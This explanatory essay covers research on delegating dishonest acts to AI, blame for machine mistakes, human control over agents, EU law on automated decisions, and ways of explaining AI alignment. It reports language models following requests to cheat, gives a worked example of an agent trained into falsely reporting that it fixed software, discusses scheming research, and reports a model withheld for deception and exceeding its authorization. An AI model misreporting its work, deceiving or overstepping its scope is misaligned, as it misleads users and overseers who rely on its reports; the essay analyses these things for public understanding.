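Köbis and colleagues' explanation is that people like to think of themselves as honest, which is hard to do while telling a machine to report a 3 as a 6. A vague instruction lets them take the money and tell themselves, or other people, that they never asked for a lie. In *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Zoe Rahwan compares telling someone exactly how to lie on a tax form with telling them to minimise the tax and ignoring how they do it.

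This can't explain the first drop in the table. People who wrote rules had to state every lie, yet about a quarter of them cheated, compared with a twentieth of those who reported for themselves. The researchers hadn't expected this. Rahwan suggests that a machine acts as a buffer even when the instructions are explicit. It may also be easier to fill in a false rule once than to lie roll after roll. However, *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) reports that delegation made people behave better in a game where a group has to contribute money to avoid a shared loss.

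The way the researchers counted cheating also makes the dial look worse. Only one of its seven positions counts as honest, so someone who set it at random would count as a cheat 86 percent of the time, which is almost exactly the rate they found. Someone choosing at random among the three sets of training data would count as a cheat 67 percent of the time. People weren't choosing at random, though. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial chose "maximize profit", whereas random choice would have put only a sixth of them there. But a person who sees accuracy and profit as two reasonable aims could choose a middle setting without meaning to lie, while it is hard to give a false rule unintentionally.

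In Study 2, about half of the participants delegated whichever interface they had. Köbis and colleagues had predicted that people would be keener to delegate when the interface was vague, as they should have been if they were looking for deniability. Perhaps people take advantage of a vague instruction when they are offered one but don't seek one out.

### Knowing what the dial does

The three interfaces differ in several ways, so the first two studies can't show which difference matters. *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation* (Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues, 2025) kept the dial, as an on-screen slider, and changed two things about it. Some of the 788 participants could see a table of what the program would report at each setting. For some, the ends of the slider were labeled "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating" instead of "maximize accuracy" and "maximize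 profit".

The table did not significantly change the setting people chose, which averaged 4.28 out of 7 with the table and 4.09 without it. People who had the table did use it, since they tried between seven and eight positions before committing, compared with about three for the others, and they predicted their winnings more accurately.

The labels made a large difference. With "accuracy" and "profit", the average setting was 4.80, and 11 percent of people chose the fully honest end. With "honesty" and "cheating", the average was 3.56, and 30 percent chose the honest end. (Another 20 percent chose "maximize cheating", so the word hardly put everyone off.)

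This helps separate two meanings of "deniability". The first is not knowing what the machine will do. Users who had watched a preview turn 3s into 6s couldn't claim that, yet they cheated just as much, so uncertainty about the machine doesn't seem to be what tempts people. The second is not having to call the act a lie, and the effect of the labels fits that explanation fairly well.

But the labels may also have changed what people thought the rules were. Engelmann and colleagues ask what is supposed to be wrong with maximising profit in a paid experiment, and participants did rate a high setting as more permissible when the label was "profit". Some may have thought the researchers were offering them a legitimate option, and so had no wrongdoing to deny.

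### Requests in ordinary language

People now instruct most machines in words, which can be as explicit as a rule or as vague as a setting on a dial. In Study 3, Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to each write two instructions for reporting the ten rolls, one for a chatbot and one for another person. The participants then entered the numbers they had wanted each to report.

By that measure, 25 percent of the instructions were dishonest, about the same as with rules and far below the share with the dial. The deniability account does not easily explain this, because the researchers themselves had listed ordinary language among the interfaces that let people be vague. Some participants were vague. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* quotes one who wrote "Just do what you think is the right thing to do" and then added that a bit more money wouldn't make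 them too sad. A participant in a later tax experiment was more direct, writing "Taxes are theft. Report 0 income."

One likely reason for the lower rate is that the text box starts empty, so even a hint about money has to come from the user, whereas the dial has a ready-made "maximize profit" setting. Participants in Study 3 had also just watched videos of a chatbot following honest, partly dishonest and fully dishonest instructions, so the possibility of cheating was explicit.

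The writers may also have understated what they wanted. When other people read the instructions, they classed 40 percent as dishonest, mostly because they saw more requests for a little cheating than the writers did. The writers may have hinted at cheating in a way they could later deny, or they may have worded honest instructions clumsily, and the readers had no way to tell which.

In the die-roll task, people did not ask the chatbot to cheat significantly more than they asked the human (p = .12). The researchers repeated the experiment with a tax game, in which people earned money by sorting numbers and had to declare their income, and 35 percent of what they declared went to the Red Cross. The 695 people in the analysis wanted a human to declare 85.0 percent of their income on average and a machine to declare 82.9 percent. That difference was significant but small, and people who read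 the instructions couldn't detect it.

The gap between human and machine agents was larger when participants chose an agent by its past reports instead of instructing it. They preferred dishonest agents of both kinds, but were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. This fits the deniability account better than the written instructions do, because participants didn't have to put a request into words.

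The biggest difference was in how often agents carried out dishonest requests. In the die-roll task, human agents carried out 42 percent of the requests for maximum cheating and GPT-4 carried out 93 percent, even though the human agents could earn a bonus by doing what the writer wanted. In the tax game, the rates were 26 percent for humans and 61 percent for GPT-4. The most effective remedy was a sentence at the end of the user's message forbidding false reports, which a user who wants to cheat is unlikely to add. The language models dated from 2023 and 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones. But a machine that refuses less often than people do can increase cheating even if users ask for no more of it.

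### Whether users thought the machine was deciding

None of these results show that people cheated because they saw the machine as making a decision. Köbis and colleagues asked participants how much control, guilt and responsibility they felt, and whether the algorithm had worked as intended. They found no clear pattern in the answers about guilt and similar feelings. They didn't ask who had decided on the false reports.

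Two people could therefore turn the dial to "maximize profit" with opposite beliefs about it. One might think that the program chose to lie and that the lie belongs to the program. The other might see the dial as a tool, like a thermostat, and not mind taking 25 cents from a research institute. Researchers could help distinguish these explanations by asking users of all three interfaces who decided that the 3 should become a 6. If the first explanation is right, those who answer "the program" should have cheated more.

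Tontrup and Sprigman (2025), in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, came closer to asking this. Their participants divided $10 between themselves and a stranger and could involve ChatGPT in the decision, although involving it made the experiment take much longer. About 35 percent did, and they gave the stranger significantly less. ChatGPT carried out the transfer by telling the stranger a payment code. To check whether people were just responding to having a go-between, the researchers gave a control group an ordinary computer program that followed the same steps.

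People who held the AI more responsible for the transfer were also more likely to involve it. They may have been handing over some of the responsibility, but this is only a correlation, and people who had involved the AI may have exaggerated its responsibility afterwards to excuse themselves. The correlation is probably not due to selfish people choosing the AI, because more generous participants were more likely to involve it. If people did pass some of the responsibility to ChatGPT, they left it little to decide, because delivering a payment code takes no discretion.

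### Escaping punishment

In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) tested whether delegating to a machine protects a person from punishment for a bad result. In a laboratory at a German university, 149 people tried to solve ten picture puzzles. Each then chose whether to submit their own answers or those of an agent, which was another participant for about half of them and an algorithm for the rest. The algorithm had the same error rate as the people in the room. A random draw picked one of the submitted answers, and if it was right, a third person received extra money.

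The third person could add up to €4 to the chooser's pay or take up to €4 away. They set an amount for each possible case before learning which one had happened. The table shows the average amounts.

| Available agent | Result | Chooser used own answers | Chooser used the agent's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Success | +€2.03 | +€2.09 |
| Human | Failure | +€0.73 | +€0.83 |
| Machine | Success | +€2.38 | +€2.70 |
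| Machine | Failure | +€0.85 | +€1.30 |

After a failure, people who had relied on the machine were 44 cents better off than if the mistake had been their own (p = .041). Relying on another human left them 10 cents better off, which was not significant. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to a person.

The evidence for this is thin. One effect falls just below the usual significance threshold and the other well above it, but that doesn't establish that the two effects differ, and the researchers report no direct test of the 44 cents against the 10. People who relied on the machine also did 32 cents better after a success. That difference wasn't significant (p = .106), but it is close enough to 44 cents to suggest that participants may have approved of using the algorithm, whatever the outcome. The average was positive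 in every case, so most of this "punishment" was a smaller reward.

Unlike in the die-roll studies, nobody in this experiment told the machine to do anything wrong. The machine made a mistake on a puzzle, so the leniency can't show that people would be lenient toward a user who set a dial to "maximize profit." Carro and Lagnado's finding that observers blamed Henry less when he hadn't named the crime is better evidence for that, though the observers were judging a story. In a direct test, someone who had lost money through a false report would learn whether the user had written a rule or turned a dial, and could then fine the user.

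In Feier and colleagues' experiment, 56 percent of people delegated when the agent was a machine and 46 percent when it was a human, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .28). People who thought they had got more puzzles wrong were more likely to delegate to either kind of agent, which was in the interest of the person whose money was at stake.

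## Demands for approval, override and a human decision

People who let a machine act for them usually want to keep some control over it. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC in which 8 in 10 Americans wanted AI kept under human control. Those respondents could have meant at least four different things by this.

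Someone who asks an AI agent to book a train ticket can set a rule beforehand, such as a £60 limit. They can make the agent show them the ticket and wait for approval before it pays. They can let it buy the ticket and override it afterwards by cancelling. Or they can have it list the trains, then decide themselves which one to book.

Setting a rule suits a machine that executes rules, because the rule determines what the machine will do. A householder who has set a thermostat to 19 degrees gains nothing by approving each firing of the boiler, and no driver could approve 15 changes of brake pressure a second. Approval is more useful when the machine has discretion. A £60 spending limit doesn't stop an agent from choosing a cheap train that arrives after the meeting, but a user who checks the ticket before approving it can. Overriding also suits a machine with discretion, provided that the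 person notices the mistake while they can still undo it. They may be able to get a refund on a ticket but not recover a deleted file.

People who don't think a machine should settle the matter at all naturally demand that a human decide. Most of Bigman and Gray's participants took this view of risky surgery, although they were happy for the doctor to have a computer's advice.

This pairing describes what each kind of control can achieve. What people ask for doesn't always follow it.

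### Small changes to a fixed formula

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, studied people's reluctance to use a good algorithm once they know it makes mistakes. In their first study, 288 people used nine facts about each of 20 real high school students to predict the student's percentile rank on a maths test. More accurate predictions earned more money. Participants could use a statistical model's predictions, which they knew were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

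Only 32 percent of participants chose the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged. That share rose to 76 percent when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73 percent when they could replace 10 of the 20 predictions.

A second study, with 816 people, varied the size of the permitted adjustment. When people couldn't change the model's predictions, 47 percent chose to use it. When they could move each prediction by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, 71, 71 and 68 percent did. The 2-percentile limit gave people very little control, since the model was typically wrong by 17.5 percentiles, and they moved its predictions by only 1.33 on average. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the result but don't much mind how little.

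The wording may have helped. In the first study, the option without adjustments began "Use only the statistical model's estimated percentiles", while the adjustable version let people change the predictions "if need be", which suggests that the model will sometimes need correcting and that the participant will know when. An adjustable model is also never worse than a fixed one for people who trust themselves to leave it alone. But that advantage is tiny when adjustments are limited to 2 percentiles, so it can't easily explain a jump of 21 points.

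People wanted to correct the model's individual predictions even though it was a formula and, by the reasoning above, they should have cared instead about how the analysts built it. They also wanted to adjust predictions made by a person. In a further study, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some people the model's predictions and others the predictions of an earlier participant. Permission to adjust the predictions by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who used the model's from 46 to 69 percent, and the share who used the other person's from 21 to 41 percent. People seem to want the final say over any adviser they expect to be wrong sometimes, whether or not it has a mind.

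Having some control at first also made people more willing to give it up. In the third study, everyone used the model for ten predictions and then chose a method for ten more. Of those who had been able to adjust the model, 30 percent chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12 percent of those who hadn't. People may like a process more after taking part in it. It could also be that those who couldn't adjust the model never made predictions of their own, and so never found out how hard the task was.

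### Irritation with everyday software

Software can also take a choice away without making an obvious mistake, and users may want to resist when it does. Psychologists call this urge "reactance". In *Exploring Peoples' Perception of Autonomy and Reactance in Everyday AI Interactions*, Sankaran, Zhang and colleagues (2021) showed 328 people videos of someone using eight invented applications, including a thermostat, a navigation system, a film recommender and a social media feed. To remind them that the software used AI, half of the participants saw a brain-like icon and a note that it was analysing data. The other half saw an explanation of why the software had made each suggestion. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 5, how much control each application left the user and how much it might annoy them.

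Neither the reminder nor the explanations had a significant effect overall. The application mattered more, with reactance highest for the social media feed (3.11) and lowest for the fitness coach (2.57) and the navigation system (2.58). One participant complained that the feed restricted its owner to certain topics. Another thought that working out routes was "a task best done by algorithms".

People gave the thermostat one of the lowest scores for leaving the user in control (3.48) but also one of the lowest for reactance (2.71). Sankaran and colleagues suggest that people don't resent losing a choice when they are unsure what they would have chosen. Explaining the thermostat's settings raised reactance by about a quarter of a point, while explaining a route lowered it by about a third of a point. A driver can act on being told that the usual road is closed, but a resident can do much less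 with an explanation of why the living room is at 20 degrees.

The study provides little evidence on whether people want more control over a machine because they think it makes decisions. The reminder barely changed participants' beliefs, since agreement that the applications used AI was 3.90 with it and 3.76 without. Participants also rated how "the user" in the video might feel, and people may expect others to be more or less annoyed than they would be themselves. Most participants were under 25.

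### Feeling in control of a car

Drivers of partly automated cars face a version of this problem. Psychologists use the term "sense of agency" for a person's feeling that they control their own actions and, through those actions, outside events. This differs from agency attribution, which is a judgement about something other than oneself. Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019), in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, review how researchers measure the sense of agency and what might preserve it.

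The simplest measure is to ask people. A less direct one uses an effect called intentional binding. A person watches a fast clock hand and presses a key, and a tone follows 250 milliseconds later. Afterwards they say where the hand was at the press or at the tone. People who caused the tone tend to place the two events closer together than they were. If someone places the press 15 milliseconds later than they do when no tone follows, and the tone 45 milliseconds earlier than they do when it plays by itself, the perceived gap has shrunk by 60 milliseconds. The effect disappears when the movement is involuntary. The measure is awkward to use in traffic because it needs many repetitions and doesn't always agree with what people report.

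The usual theory is that people feel in control when what they sense matches what they predicted from their own movements. When a car steers itself, the driver makes few movements on which to base predictions. Wen and colleagues therefore suggest that the feeling depends on whether the car does what the driver intended. If they are right, drivers could feel in control simply because the car did what they would have done, and the feeling would be a poor guide to who could prevent a crash.

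Novakazi, Johansson and colleagues (2021), in *Who’s in charge?*, asked 20 drivers about this after about 90 minutes on real roads around San Francisco. Their Volvo had two modes. In one, it helped with steering and speed, and the driver remained responsible. In the other, available only in dense traffic, it took over completely and gave the driver up to a minute to resume control. A person hidden in the back seat was actually driving. The researchers explained both modes beforehand, in writing and in speech.

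The drivers were supposed to feel responsible in the first mode but not in the second, and only two of the 20 did. Most felt responsible in both. Some said this was because they could switch the system on and off, and ten mentioned being in the driver's seat. Feeling responsible for a car that is driving itself is a fairly safe mistake. It is more worrying that some drivers thought the steering assistance was so good that they weren't needed. Others felt as if they were competing with the car for control, although they could turn the assistance off at any time.

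People can leave the timing of a handover partly to the machine. In Novakazi and colleagues' study, the car offered to take over when traffic was dense enough, and asked the driver to resume control when it no longer was. But the driver had to accept the offer by holding down a button, and could switch the system off at any time. *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?* (2025) studied similar handovers on a public highway, where 16 drivers switched between manual driving and two levels of automation and made errors in moving between modes. *Examining Drivers’ Sense of Agency When Operating Level 3 Automated Vehicles* (2026) studied such transitions with 33 people in a simulator, for cars that drive themselves but can ask the driver to take over. It treated the drivers' sense of agency, their trust and their agreement with the car's handoff decisions as separate questions. This is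 sensible, because a driver can think that the car was right to hand over and still feel that the car was in charge.

### The cost of a manual mode

Drivers who want to be able to take over may be asking for more blame. The abstract of Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024), in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*,

 describes a "human thirst for illusory control" that has real costs. Their experiments show both the wish and the cost.

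Dinerstein (2024) reports in *The Illusion of Control* that 97 Americans chose between two self-driving cars that were identical except that one had a manual mode and cost 10 percent more. The cars drove better than people do, yet most participants wanted to pay for the manual mode. In another study, 136 Norwegians read about a self-driving car that swerved into traffic and badly hurt two people. Half read that the car had no manual mode, and the other half read that it had one but the owner had chosen to let the car drive. People condemned the owner more when the car had a manual mode. They still held the manufacturer more liable than the owner, but less so than when the car had no manual mode. Arnestad and colleagues found the same pattern for a robot surgeon, a program that reads X-rays and one that picks shares.

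The extra blame looks unfair in the car story, because nobody could have grabbed the wheel in time and the owner had picked the safer driver. A later experiment with 454 Americans suggests why people blame the owner anyway. When the car had a manual mode, participants saw the owner as more of a cause of the accident and found it easier to imagine how the owner could have prevented it. Beckers and colleagues' participants reasoned similarly about Robyn, whom they judged partly for using the car at all.

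Blaming the human is easier to defend in the story about shares. A financial planner left a widow's savings to a program, which put everything into one company that went bankrupt hours later. A planner who could override the program had some time to notice that it had bought shares in only one company. So a manual mode can give a person real control, depending on how long they have to use it.

### What people ask for and what they do

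Surveys regularly find that people want more control over AI than they have. In Pew Research Center's *AI in Americans’ lives*, 57 percent said they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, and 61 percent wanted more control. Gleeson (2026), in *53% of US adults feel they have no say*, reports another Pew survey, in which 53 percent felt they had "not too much" control, or none, over the use of AI in medical care.

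A British poll of 2,000 adults distinguished between kinds of control, which these questions don't. InternetUA's *84% британців не готові передавати ШІ-агентам значний контроль* (2026) reports that 27 percent preferred an AI agent that prepares each action and waits for approval, 23 percent would let it do routine tasks alone but wanted to approve the important steps, and 34 percent would give it no control at all. The 84 percent in the headline, described as not ready to hand agents significant control, is the sum of these three groups, so it includes the 23 percent who would let an agent do routine tasks unsupervised.

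People who use agents every day gradually stop approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed the use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which at the time asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. Over the same sort of period, users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns instead of 5 percent. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

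Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action, while experienced ones let the agent work and override it when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction. But people who dislike working with an agent are unlikely to reach 750 sessions, so some of the change may have occurred because those users left. An agent that doesn't stop for permission also works longer at a stretch, so the user has more time to interrupt each turn.

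On complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches. Users who rely on these questions can still decide, but they depend on the agent to identify when a decision is needed.

Approval can become a habit as well. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 percent of the agent's permission requests. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, since most of the requests were probably harmless, so the company hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

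These testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was replacing most of these requests with an automatic check, which gave it a reason to stress how badly people do. Still, the decline over a session is hard to explain unless people stop reading.

Users rejected plans much more often, turning down 39 percent of those the agent proposed. A plan sets out the approach the agent has chosen, which users may well have views on. A request to run a single command gives them little to judge unless they understand the command. Some of the rejections were probably just requests for changes, but as a whole they show people using their power of approval where the agent had the most discretion. Similarly, one of the companion builders Feng and colleagues interviewed let her companion choose a takeaway but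 not pay for it.

The results suggest that many of the 27 percent who want to approve every action would soon approve without looking, though they don't show that people are insincere when they ask pollsters for control. Programmers who use an agent hundreds of times also aren't typical of the public, and they can usually undo what the agent does.

### What counts as a decision in European law

European law also separates machines that decide from machines that don't, but it draws the line in two different places.

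Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. This amounts to a right to have a human decide instead. Exceptions include decisions that the person has explicitly consented to or that a contract requires. In those two cases, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result, which is closer to an override.

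This test applies regardless of how the machine works. If a bank's website automatically refuses everyone who earns less than €20,000, the program has no discretion, because somebody at the bank set the rule in advance. The refusal is still an automated decision, and the regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered who makes the decision when a machine and a person are both involved. A German woman had been refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender a poor score for her. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the lender decided. The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, there would be a gap in people's legal protection. The lender could say a human had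 made the decision, and the agency, which knew how it had calculated the score, could say it hadn't decided anything.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closer to the everyday distinction. It defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The preamble says the definition shouldn't cover systems that automatically execute rules "defined solely by natural persons". That exclusion is almost the same as asking whether somebody decided beforehand what the machine does in each situation.

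The table compares these tests with the amount of discretion the machine has.

| Case | Machine's discretion | Automated decision under Article 22? | AI system under the AI Act's definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-lock brakes with fixed thresholds release the pressure | Almost none | No | No |
| A bank's program refuses everyone below a fixed income | None | Yes | No |
| A lender nearly always follows a credit score learned from past borrowers | Little in any one case | Yes | Probably |
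| A chatbot leaves a point out of an answer | A good deal | Not normally | Yes |

Article 22 differs from ordinary speech in what it treats as a decision. People readily say that the chatbot "decided" to leave something out, though the omission rarely has a legal effect on anyone. The bank's program executes a rule as simple as a thermostat's, but the applicant has a right to challenge the result because of its effect on them.

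Lay judgements and the SCHUFA ruling also differ in how they treat a person working with the machine. In Arnestad and colleagues' experiments, participants shifted blame onto a human simply because that human could step in. The Court looked at how much the lender's staff relied on the score in practice. By that standard, a clerk who approves whatever the computer recommends, like a programmer clicking through permission requests, doesn't turn the computer's output into a human decision.

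## How to explain AI alignment to people who hold these intuitions

Someone explaining AI to the public has to use the word "decision" as readers already understand it. This makes it harder to explain alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, because two familiar ways of describing a chatbot each leave out part of the problem. Readers who are told that a chatbot "only does what it was programmed to do" will assume that somebody wrote the behaviour, and may reasonably wonder why that person doesn't delete it. Saying that the chatbot "decided to" do something tells them nothing about the company that trained it and sells it.

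### Misbehaviour that nobody wrote

Suppose a company trains an AI agent to repair faults in software. The agent writes a report after each task, and a grading program awards points for it. A report that the fault is fixed earns 1 point, and an honest admission of failure earns 0.3. The grader compares only some of the reports with the software itself, and a false report that it catches earns nothing. If c is the share of reports that the grader checks, an agent that has failed to fix the fault can expect:

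points for falsely reporting success = (1 − c) × 1 + c × 0 = 1 − c

points for admitting failure = 0.3

If the grader checks one report in ten, a false report earns 0.9 points on average, three times as much as an honest one. Training strengthens whatever behavior earns more points, so over many tasks the agent increasingly reports success it hasn't had. Honest reports earn more on average only if the grader checks more than 70 percent of all reports.

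This company's code contains no instruction to misreport, but the points and the rate of checking that the company chose helped produce the behaviour. "It was programmed to" and "it decided to" both miss this, and it's what a reader most needs to know to understand why alignment is difficult.

Real training is much messier than the example, and developers often can't trace a behaviour to one feature of the training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes that developers write a structured argument about the risks before they continue training their most advanced models with rewards. The company concedes that such arguments are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because of "emergent complexity" at each new level of capability.

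### The case against saying that a model decides

People credited software with minds long before language models existed. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (Rehak, 2025) describes ELIZA, a chat program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in 1966. It put the user's own words into ready-made questions such as "Do you enjoy being X?" or, failing that, used stock phrases like "Please go on." Weizenbaum was astonished that people thought it had empathy and a personality. Telling them that ELIZA only did what its programmer had written would have been the right correction.

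Rehak thinks much the same correction applies to ChatGPT. In his view, an agent needs its own intention, an internal representation of its situation, the possibility of acting otherwise and a moment of conscious decision, and it must bear responsibility. He finds none of these in AI systems. People outside the system set its purpose, and its answers vary because developers deliberately built in some randomness. ChatGPT can't lie, he argues, because a liar has to know the truth and depart from it. When it fails, its makers adjust it, as they would any other tool.

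Some of these premises are weak. Someone who organises a lottery decides that there will be a draw but not who wins, and developers who add randomness to a model similarly don't choose the particular result. The claim that models have no internal representations is hard to reconcile with the rhyming experiments, in which researchers found a candidate rhyme inside a model before it wrote the line. Being corrected doesn't make a model a tool either, since employers correct their staff too.

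Rehak's practical objection is that talk of independent agents diverts attention from the companies and authorities that program, buy and deploy these systems for their own ends. That could be true even if a model did have intentions, because somebody would still have trained and sold it.

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, argues that a bare language model asked who first walked on the Moon is predicting which words are likely to come next, given the text it was trained on. Saying that the model "knows" the answer is convenient shorthand, but people take the word literally because the answers are so humanlike. Shanahan considers words like "believes" more appropriate for a larger system built around the model, if that system can look things up or test its answers against the world. Many AI agents now run a program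 and read the error message before trying again, so by his distinction such words are easier to justify now than they were in 2022.

A year later he, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggested a compromise in *Role Play with Large Language Models*. They proposed that a chatbot plays a character, so a writer can describe what the character wants without claiming that the software wants anything. They admit that this offers little comfort to somebody whom a chatbot has talked into sending money to a real account, because the harm is the same whether the chatbot meant to deceive or was only playing a part. That admission is a large concession to people who want to warn the public in plain words.

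In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield and colleagues question how researchers study "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Trainers told impressive stories about what the animals had signed, but when Herbert Terrace studied recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, he concluded that Nim had mostly been copying his teachers. Summerfield and colleagues see some of the same habits in research on scheming, including relying on striking anecdotes, leaving out control conditions and describing systems in ways that assume a mind from the start.

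This is good advice about evidence. It doesn't show that AI systems never scheme, and they don't argue that it does. A useful control would compare tasks where an agent would gain by misreporting its work with tasks where it would gain nothing. If the agent made false reports about equally often in both, "error" would be the better word. If false reports were much more common when the agent stood to gain, "error" would leave out something users need to know.

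### The case for saying it

Daniel Dennett argues that the predictive success of talking about beliefs shows it is more than a handy way to talk. He imagines a Martian who can predict every particle's movement but has no idea that people have beliefs. A woman answers the telephone, learns that her husband is bringing his boss home for dinner and asks him to pick up some wine. Any human listener can predict that in about an hour a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian can predict this too, after an enormous calculation, but the human's quick success will seem miraculous to it. Dennett concludes that the Martian is missing a real pattern as well as a shortcut.

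The same argument applies to the software-repairing agent. The prediction "It will tell you the fault is fixed if it thinks you won't check" is useful because it covers tasks and wordings that nobody has tried yet. It also gives users a reason to check the repair, which they wouldn't get from learning only that the system multiplies numbers and draws a token.

But the prediction comes with others that may be wrong. People expect a human liar to remember the lie, keep the story consistent and feel some discomfort when caught. An agent could misreport its work and then, if somebody asks directly, describe exactly what it failed to do. It may have learned something as narrow as "end the report on a positive note" in training. Dennett's argument therefore supports only the parts of agency talk that predict correctly. Writers can often keep the useful part by describing the pattern, as in "it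 tends to report success when nobody checks".

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) object to "programmed" for a different reason. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superhuman AI made with present methods would kill everyone. A basic point of the book is that companies grow such systems instead of building them. Engineers understand the procedure that adjusts billions of weights, but not what the resulting numbers do. A reader who understands this won't expect anyone to fix the system by removing a bad line of code. Yudkowsky and Soares also describe AI as wanting things, because a system that keeps steering towards a result is dangerous whether or not it feels anything.

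Describing an AI as "grown" corrects the misunderstanding about programming, but it can make the outcome sound like a natural event that nobody is responsible for. The word is also accurate only for the model's weights. Companies still write ordinary code around a model, for example to check passwords or block payments, and that code does execute rules. A reader who thinks the entire product was grown would have no reason to ask for more of that code.

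Yudkowsky and Soares could answer Rehak's point about responsibility fairly easily by saying that selling something it doesn't understand makes a company more responsible. People say a dog chose to bite a postman and still expect the owner to pay. The experiments on blame partly support this, since people held a negligent developer heavily responsible even when the AI had chosen the means. But mock jurors who assigned some fault to an AI often later shifted part of that fault to the user or the victim, so Rehak's worry is most serious in court.

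In January 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, released a constitution that describes the character and conduct it wants from its models. Anthropic argues there that clear rules are more predictable than judgment, make violations easier to spot and are harder for a manipulative user to argue away, but that they can't anticipate every situation and produce bad results when a model applies them where they don't serve their purpose. The company therefore generally prefers to cultivate judgment and values, and keeps firm rules mainly for cases where a mistake would be catastrophic, such as help with weapons that could kill large numbers of people.

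One of Anthropic's concerns is that training a model to follow a narrow rule might affect behaviour the rule's author never considered. Suppose a company taught a model always to recommend professional help when a user brings up an emotional subject, even when this doesn't help the user. The model might come to behave like something that cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to.

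The constitution is strong evidence against "it only does what it was programmed to do", since Anthropic openly prefers not to write most of Claude's behaviour in advance. It's much weaker evidence that Claude has good judgment, which Anthropic hopes for and has a commercial reason to advertise. Rehak could also use it to make a good reply, that if a company chooses judgment over rules, the discretion is itself a design decision and the company is answerable for it.

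### Who fixed the goal, the means and the limits

A writer can explain AI alignment without settling whether models have intentions, by telling readers who set the goal, who chose the means, and what the limits were. If a user asks an agent for a train ticket under £60, the user sets the goal, the model picks the website and the train, and the developer has decided through training how much the model picks for itself. "Picks" is a mild word, and most critics of describing models as agents would probably accept it if the sentence also names the people involved.

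The limits need more care, because they work in different ways and a user often can't see which is which.

| Limit on the ticket agent | What holds it in place | If the model starts to cross it |
|---|---|---|
| It can't spend more than £60 | Code: the payment software refuses larger sums | The payment fails |
| It shouldn't buy tickets with a stolen card | Training: the developer rewarded refusals | The model will probably refuse, but could comply |
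| It should ask before paying | A prompt: the user typed "ask me before you pay" | The model will probably ask, but could pay anyway |

A company could also enforce the last of these in code, by having the payment software wait for the user to press a button. The user would see almost the same words on the screen but have a much firmer guarantee. The assistants Sentient and GAIA had the same difference in how they held back notifications.

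Developers make a similar distinction. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists model alignment separately from sandboxing (running a model in a closed-off environment) and from safeguards that block a model's actions. A company that could rely on training alone would have little need for sandboxing.

Code is only a partial answer, because it can contain mistakes and covers only the cases its author thought of. Some limits are also too vague to write as code. No payment system can check, for example, whether the agent gave the user a fair summary of the options.

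Yudkowsky and Soares would make the more basic objection that the user may not really have set the goal. The agent that repairs software had the official goal of fixing faults, but its training rewarded convincing reports. A good explanation therefore has to distinguish the goal people gave a system from what its training encouraged, and sometimes admit that nobody knows how much the two differ. Alignment is about that difference, and an explanation that only puts "the user" in the goal column leaves it out.

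### One news story, written three ways

In late September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that the company had built the model to handle more demanding tasks with less human help. The Wall Street Journal had learned that in tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described what it had done inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it had improved in some ways, such as being less lazy, but fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it described its work to users.

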